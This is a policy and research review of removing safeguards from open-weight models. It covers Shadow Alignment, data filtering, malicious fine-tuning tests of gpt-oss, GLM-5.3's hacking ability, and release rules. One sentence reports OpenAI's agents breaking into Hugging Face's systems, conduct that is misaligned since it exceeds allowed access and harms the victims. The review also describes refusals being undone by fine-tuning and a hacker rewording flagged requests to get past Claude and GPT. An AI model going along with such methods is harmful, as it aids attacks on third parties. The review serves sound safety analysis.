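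The number of training steps a safeguard can withstand gives some idea of progress against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best methods at several hundred. Yang's paper gives inconsistent figures for its attack, ranging from 15 to 200 updates, so a safeguard that held for several hundred might have stopped it as Yang's team ran it. But if 200 updates are too few, an attacker can run 2,000, which would still take only hours at the speed of Yang's attack.

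## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Safeguards added to a finished model are limited because the model has already learned the material that developers want to keep from an attacker. Yang and colleagues' first recommendation was to filter harmful text out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of this idea. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models.

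A model that refuses to explain something dangerous can look the same to a user as one that doesn't know it, but the difference matters once someone can train the model. Refusal is a general behavior, and training on Yang's 100 examples reversed it. Knowledge consists of many separate facts, and to restore them an attacker has to find them and train the model on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is the main argument for removing it from the data before pretraining.

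### Sorting the data

O'Brien's team used the biology part of the WMDP test rather than real weapons instructions, because the knowledge that part covers is fairly harmless in itself. TAR's developers had also relied on WMDP.

The filter had two stages. The first used a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. A second pass removed terms with little relevance to biological risk, leaving 6,178. A simple text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the web pages in the main dataset. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

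The team's strong filter deletes everything the search flags, without using the classifier. Their weak filter does the same for most of the training, but uses the classifier in the last part, when the data contain much more science. In that part, the weak filter removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, surely a much higher share than on the web, so most of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless.

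Even the most expensive version of the filter needed little computing compared with the training itself:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.8%

The ratio here is the number of arithmetic operations for building and running the filter divided by the number for training one model. The larger drawback is that a developer has to decide before training what to remove. Correcting a mistake in the filter means training again, which took about 15,600 GPU hours for each of these fairly small models. The team's computing contract for all its pretraining cost $476,000.

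### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the filter was the main difference between them. None had any chat or refusal training, so a low score could not come from refusing to answer.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore discarded 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a second version of the test that presents each of the four options separately and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

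| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the options were hidden. They scored nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still eliminate some wrong answers without being able to identify the right one. General ability barely fell, and the weak filter even raised the average, mostly through a gain on a reading test.

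However, even the unfiltered model was weak at specialist biology. It scored 43% on the same questions with the options shown, while an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 65%. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning some specialist biology, but it doesn't show how well filtering would work on a strong model.

### Teaching the knowledge back

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers. Each attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

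Those safeguards were two versions of circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Before any attack, circuit breaking had done about as well as filtering. The researchers left out TAR because it took a lot of compute to run and had done badly in other teams' tests.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is encouraging, because harmless training often weakens refusals. However, Wikipedia text was a milder test than the biology text Qi's team had used to reveal TAR's weaknesses.

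The paper also lists the largest attacks in ten earlier studies that tried to extract this kind of biological knowledge from language models. One was by Tamirisa's team, which developed TAR, and another by Qi's team, which retested it. Two others, by Che and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, examined methods for removing knowledge from finished models. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

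| Study | Most examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attack on the filtered models ran for 20 times as many steps as the longest attack by TAR's developers, but it processed only 2.5 times as many examples because each step used a smaller batch. The 2.5 figure is rough, since a study's largest batch and longest run may come from different experiments. The table shows how long the attacks ran, which can be much longer than they needed to. Yang's attack, by comparison, showed the smaller models 100 examples 25 times, or 2,500 in all.

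In the University of Oxford's announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper more cautiously describes 10,000 training steps as "not a very large amount" and notes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has the data.

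O'Brien's team expect the data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, with help from experts, on a good training set. This is plausible but untested, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be. Needing such a training set would still be a much greater obstacle than Yang's attackers faced, since language models wrote all of their examples.

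### What researchers found in 2026

Filtering has been less consistently effective in later work. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens inside them. They tried the second method because a model can learn from fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

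Both methods worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With token removal, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/7,000 of the computing power.

The results for tampering were more mixed. Undoing token removal in the largest model took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, an older method that removes knowledge after pretraining. Undoing document filtering, the method closest to O'Brien's, took only 1.5 times as much. This suggests that the tenfold advantage depends heavily on the details, but does not refute it, because the comparison was with RMU rather than circuit breaking, and medicine is a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP.

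In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) undid document filtering with about 3,000 times less text than the 305 million tokens O'Brien's team used. Their model had about 1 billion weights and needed roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. But the two studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer exam questions. Their model was also much smaller and had far less pretraining. Still, anyone who quotes the 305 million figure should say what the test measured.

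Their own method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary updates, the program makes one update that worsens the model's predictions of medical text. In the 1-billion-weight model, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with almost no loss on general text. The gain over filtering alone was only threefold in their smallest model, so the trend with size is promising, but two million tokens is still a small amount for an attacker.

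Maiwald's team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that work with protein sequences instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on those proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The team concludes that filtering is not durable against an attacker with modest computing power and the relevant data. The data were easy to get in this case because most are public, but data for other kinds of knowledge may be harder to get.

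The most direct challenge is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much of the Deep Ignorance models' measured resistance comes from how the weights happen to express the model, not from missing information. In attacks of 293 steps, a filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. On new questions it scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, a small gap given how much the three runs varied. These attacks are too short to show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but they weaken the argument that a model that relearns slowly must lack the knowledge.

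### Information from elsewhere

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but an attacker can supply that information in the prompt. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document may not need the model much. That is a fair point about looking up a fact, but less so about a long task that requires combining many documents.

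A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. In the protein experiments, for example, models trained without viral proteins still made 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models made at predicting the effects of viral mutations as both grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They must have drawn on what they had learned from other proteins. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. None of the models in these studies had more than 7 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in models that can reason through a problem. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

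Filtering also removes dual-use knowledge, a problem Lermen's team had raised. For example, the WMDP questions cover viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Filtering also weakens the model's knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44, about a third of the increase on medical questions.

A company that hosts its model could give trusted customers a database of the material removed from training, but this would not help people who download the weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines the sensitive knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. The developer could keep a complete version for trusted users. In small models, the deletion was about as hard to undo as strict filtering.

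### What filtering would have done to Shadow Alignment

O'Brien's team distinguish knowledge from what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. A propensity does not depend on precise facts, and they suspect that filtering cannot durably suppress it. They tested this on two chat models with 1.7 billion weights trained by another group, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing sample answers. The models were small, but this is the closest available test of filtering against an attack like Yang's.

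Hate speech, one of Yang's three held-out areas, takes no specialist knowledge, and ordinary crime, another, usually takes little. Malware, the third, requires skill, but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which few developers would want to leave out of the training data. So filtering probably would not have prevented most of what Yang's team measured. This is an inference, since none of these studies ran Shadow Alignment on a filtered model.

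The violation rate would also have hidden much of any benefit from filtering. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but completely false answers to medical questions. In Yang's test, a false answer about malware would have counted as a violation, just like a correct one.

Filtering could have made more difference to requests that depend on expert knowledge, such as those about developing weapons, which Yang's main test did not cover.

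## What the finding means for releasing model weights

Shadow Alignment showed that a model's refusals should count for very little when a developer decides whether to publish its weights. Yang's team removed refusals in one GPU hour, and each of the 21 open-weight models in TamperBench was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. The developer needs to assess how much the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals, and to do so before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

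The models in the 2023 experiments posed fairly little danger without their refusals, because they were small and weak by later standards and their answers were often vague. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so the loss of refusals matters more now.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers acted as a skilled attacker would. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it had become. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

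They used reinforcement learning in both fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they had it solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked on these as an agent, writing and running code over many steps.

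Shadow Alignment made models willing to answer but left their abilities roughly unchanged. OpenAI's training goes well beyond this because it was also meant to raise the models' abilities. It should reduce refusals too, since a model earns no reward for a task it declines. Some attackers have the skill and computing power to copy OpenAI's training, though it requires more of both than training on 100 examples.

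The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with closed models and other open ones. It did worse than o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in both fields. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches this level needs additional safeguards. So even after hostile training, gpt-oss stayed below a limit that OpenAI had set in advance.

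To see what the release would add, the researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models. They found that it might slightly increase the biological capability available to anyone who downloads models, but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This test is a much better basis for deciding on a release than a refusal test, though its "worst case" is only the worst that one team managed in 2025. The weights stay in circulation, and later attackers may have better training data or better software to run the model with. OpenAI was also testing its own product against a limit it had set itself.

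A developer that relies only on the comparison with other open models can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. After ten releases the best open model scores 70, though no single developer has advanced the frontier by much. A fixed limit like the "High" level would catch this, as long as the developer does not move it. OpenAI compared its model with both other open models and o3, and the comparison with o3 matters more.

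### How capable open models had become by autumn 2026

By the following summer, the strongest open models came from China. In June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and tested it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

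The model's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. CAISI sent it 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as developing sabotage tools, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But when ten tasks asked it to build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) with no malicious framing, it refused none of them. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

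CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse because they cover only what people can get by prompting, and anyone running the model themselves can remove the refusals. The agency did not test a version without refusals, but this probably made little difference to the exploit scores, since the model never refused those tasks. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss for greater ability, which CAISI did not do with GLM-5.2. Such training could matter a good deal, as Z.ai's next model showed.

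Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, with no new pretraining or change of design. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards taking control. The table lists Z.ai's scores beside those that CAISI measured, including one for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested with the UK AI Security Institute.

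| Model | Weights | CAISI's tests | Z.ai's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | not given | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | not given | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | closed | not given | 78.0% |

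The two columns nearly agree wherever both have a figure, so the developer's score for GLM-5.3 is credible. That score is close to CAISI's score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and considered too dangerous to release widely. A well-equipped laboratory brought an open model most of the way to that level by fine-tuning it. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training effort, but the result shows that a test of a published model can greatly underestimate what the model could do after someone trains it further.

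### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen note that, according to critics, such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

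The critics are right, because only one of these protections, the training to refuse malicious tasks, stays with a downloaded copy, and Shadow Alignment removes that kind of safeguard. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release.

A delay can still be useful, because the developer might discover something bad enough to keep the weights private, and partners can start repairing the flaws the model finds. Two weeks is long enough for some testing but very short for repairs, since organisations that use the affected software also have to install the corrected version.

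In September, Anthropic published its own tests of the released model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but twelve days earlier CAISI had separately ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

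The comparison with Claude is only partly informative because stronger refusals would have done little to stop someone with GLM-5.3's weights, though they would have deterred casual users and made Z.ai's hosted service safer. Anthropic's team also tested the model with its restrictions removed, and it complied with every harmful request in the test. The team found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports both results in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

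An attacker can run a downloaded model as often as they like, so a success rate of one in eight, which would be poor for an ordinary product, may still be useful to them. How much repetition helps depends on whether the successes were spread across many flaws or concentrated in a few easy ones. The flaws were already known, so the exploits would mainly threaten people who had not updated their browsers.

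GLM-5.3 had more difficulty with longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models still did better.

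### Copies with the refusals already removed

Most people who want a model without refusals no longer have to alter one themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November, according to Stokel-Walker. Because the count relies on labels, it may include several versions of the same model and miss altered models without a label. It also doesn't show how many people download these models, or why.

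Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that answers every request doesn't clearly break that rule. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but it left up other versions that don't refuse requests, including some from the same maker. The company did not answer questions about how it decides which models to remove.

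Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing altered models to everyone. Hosting rules can therefore make a modest difference by keeping these models away from people who would not bother to make or look for one, though they can't remove copies from private machines.

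Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that the developer of one program for removing refusals attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. The developer has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures that would confirm or refute the claim. In the same article, Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals who investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

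Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 study that traced refusal to a single direction inside models, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He said he wants research into a middle way between full developer control and almost no restrictions, so that people could customise a model without removing all of its protection. No such method exists yet for models whose weights are released, because anyone who can change one restriction can generally change the rest.

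### Holding back the most capable models

The best argument for restricting some releases is that they are irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use or withdraw it. If the developer has underestimated the model, it cannot correct the mistake.

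On this view, a delay gives defenders time. The institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that period to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders instead of the public for this purpose. Fasano and colleagues say that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

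Open models are also cheap to run. In one of AISI's tests, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than the others. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need the best model. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests, and when DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again.

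The hardest problem for this position is getting other countries to agree. A restriction in the United States would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, and attackers need only one strong model from anywhere. The loudest warnings also come from companies that would benefit from a restriction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with advanced cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3. Lawfare quotes a source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months.

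The warning can be right despite the commercial motive behind it, and AISI, which has no product to sell, measured the same narrowing gap. The argument for withholding weights is strongest when a model would be clearly ahead of every other open model, because withholding one that is no better than a model already in circulation would protect nobody.

### Releasing openly, and the risk a model adds

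Supporters of open release start from what attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. They wanted studies of misuse to measure marginal risk, the difference that open models make:

added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The first steps in their framework are to name a specific threat, describe how serious it would be without open models, and assess how well existing defences handle it. The next are to give evidence of the risk that open models add, explain how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. They applied the framework to research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, and concluded that the existing studies were not sufficient to establish the added risk.

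Yang and colleagues reported a 99% violation rate for Shadow Alignment, but without a comparison with search engines or models that never had safety training, that rate is compatible with almost no added risk. They favoured open release themselves.

Releasing weights also has benefits. Organisations can run an open model on private machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Much of the research on how refusals work and how to make them more durable needs access to the weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with the open model GLM-5.2 because safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. Axios also reports a claim by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

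Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have the advantage because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from new tools. Saxe adds that AI capable of deceiving people had been widely available for years without transforming how attackers work. He accepts that removing a model's safety training and fine-tuning it for attacks can make an open model more useful to criminals than a closed one. He still concludes that American companies should publish more, partly because abandoning the market to others would be risky.

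Evidence from July 2026 supported the relaxed view. The American and British institutes found that Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the threat may not justify the level of alarm. But only weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark. An estimate of added risk can go out of date quickly, and a developer has to make a new one for each release.

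Some supporters of open models have become less certain. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and has long argued for them, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise that month. He also takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is responding, with more people and money going into repairs. The disclosures don't show how much of the trouble came from open models, and the added-risk argument depends on that figure.

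### Protecting what attackers would target

A third group doubts that release decisions can do much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on making computer systems more secure. He argues that they should plan for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as the best closed ones on their own computer.

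Uren's main example involves closed models. A hacker of doubtful skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He told the models he was running authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren argues that defensive and criminal hacking look the same unless the user's intentions are known, so refusals can't reliably separate them, even in a model whose refusals can't be removed.

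This also weakens the contrast between closed and open models, at least in cybersecurity. Hosting the models gave the two companies a chance to notice the attacks but apparently did not stop them. Uren thinks the same hacker could now carry out such attacks with an open model on his own machine.

Better security helps whichever model an attacker uses, including models not yet released. But it is slow and expensive, and much of the world's software runs on equipment that its owners rarely update. This gives people who want to protect society a reason to support delaying some releases. If organisations need six months to install security fixes, delaying an unusually capable model by six months is far more useful than delaying it by two weeks.

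The approach also works better for some dangers than for others. A company can patch a software flaw on millions of machines within days, and the model that found the flaw can help write the patch. A vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to develop and distribute. The case for holding back weights is therefore stronger for a model that would help someone make a biological weapon than for one that is equally good at finding browser flaws. OpenAI tests the two fields separately, which allows for this difference in a way that a single refusal score would not.

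### Rules for people who modify a model

Governments could also regulate the people who alter models. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to meet duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, some people who modify such a model also count as providers. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

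Shadow Alignment comes nowhere near this. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Yang's team showed the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat 100 examples 15 times. At roughly 250 tokens for each question and answer, that makes 375,000 tokens. Pretraining had used 2 trillion. The two amounts of computing are

attack: 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 375,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁶

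threshold: ⅓ × 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 5.2 × 10²²

The attack would have needed about 1.8 million times as much computing to reach the threshold. The gap is usually wider for newer models, because developers pretrain them on more data, while removing refusals takes no more examples than before. Editing the weights directly, without training, uses almost no computing that the rule could count. When the original model's training compute is unknown, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of a fixed figure, which makes it at least about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

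The Commission had good reason to set the threshold high. Thousands of companies and researchers fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, and a threshold low enough to cover Shadow Alignment would make nearly all of them providers. A lower threshold would also achieve little against someone who uploads an altered model anonymously. A rule against harmful modifications would have to depend on what a modification does, not how much computing it takes. For example, it could cover people who knowingly distribute models altered for crime.

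That leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. Developers of the most capable models, classified under the Act as posing systemic risk, must still assess and reduce that risk if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, calls for them to use safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit the way they release the model. Refusal training alone would not meet that standard for open weights. A developer would need evidence, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, that the model stays within acceptable limits after a determined attempt to make it dangerous.
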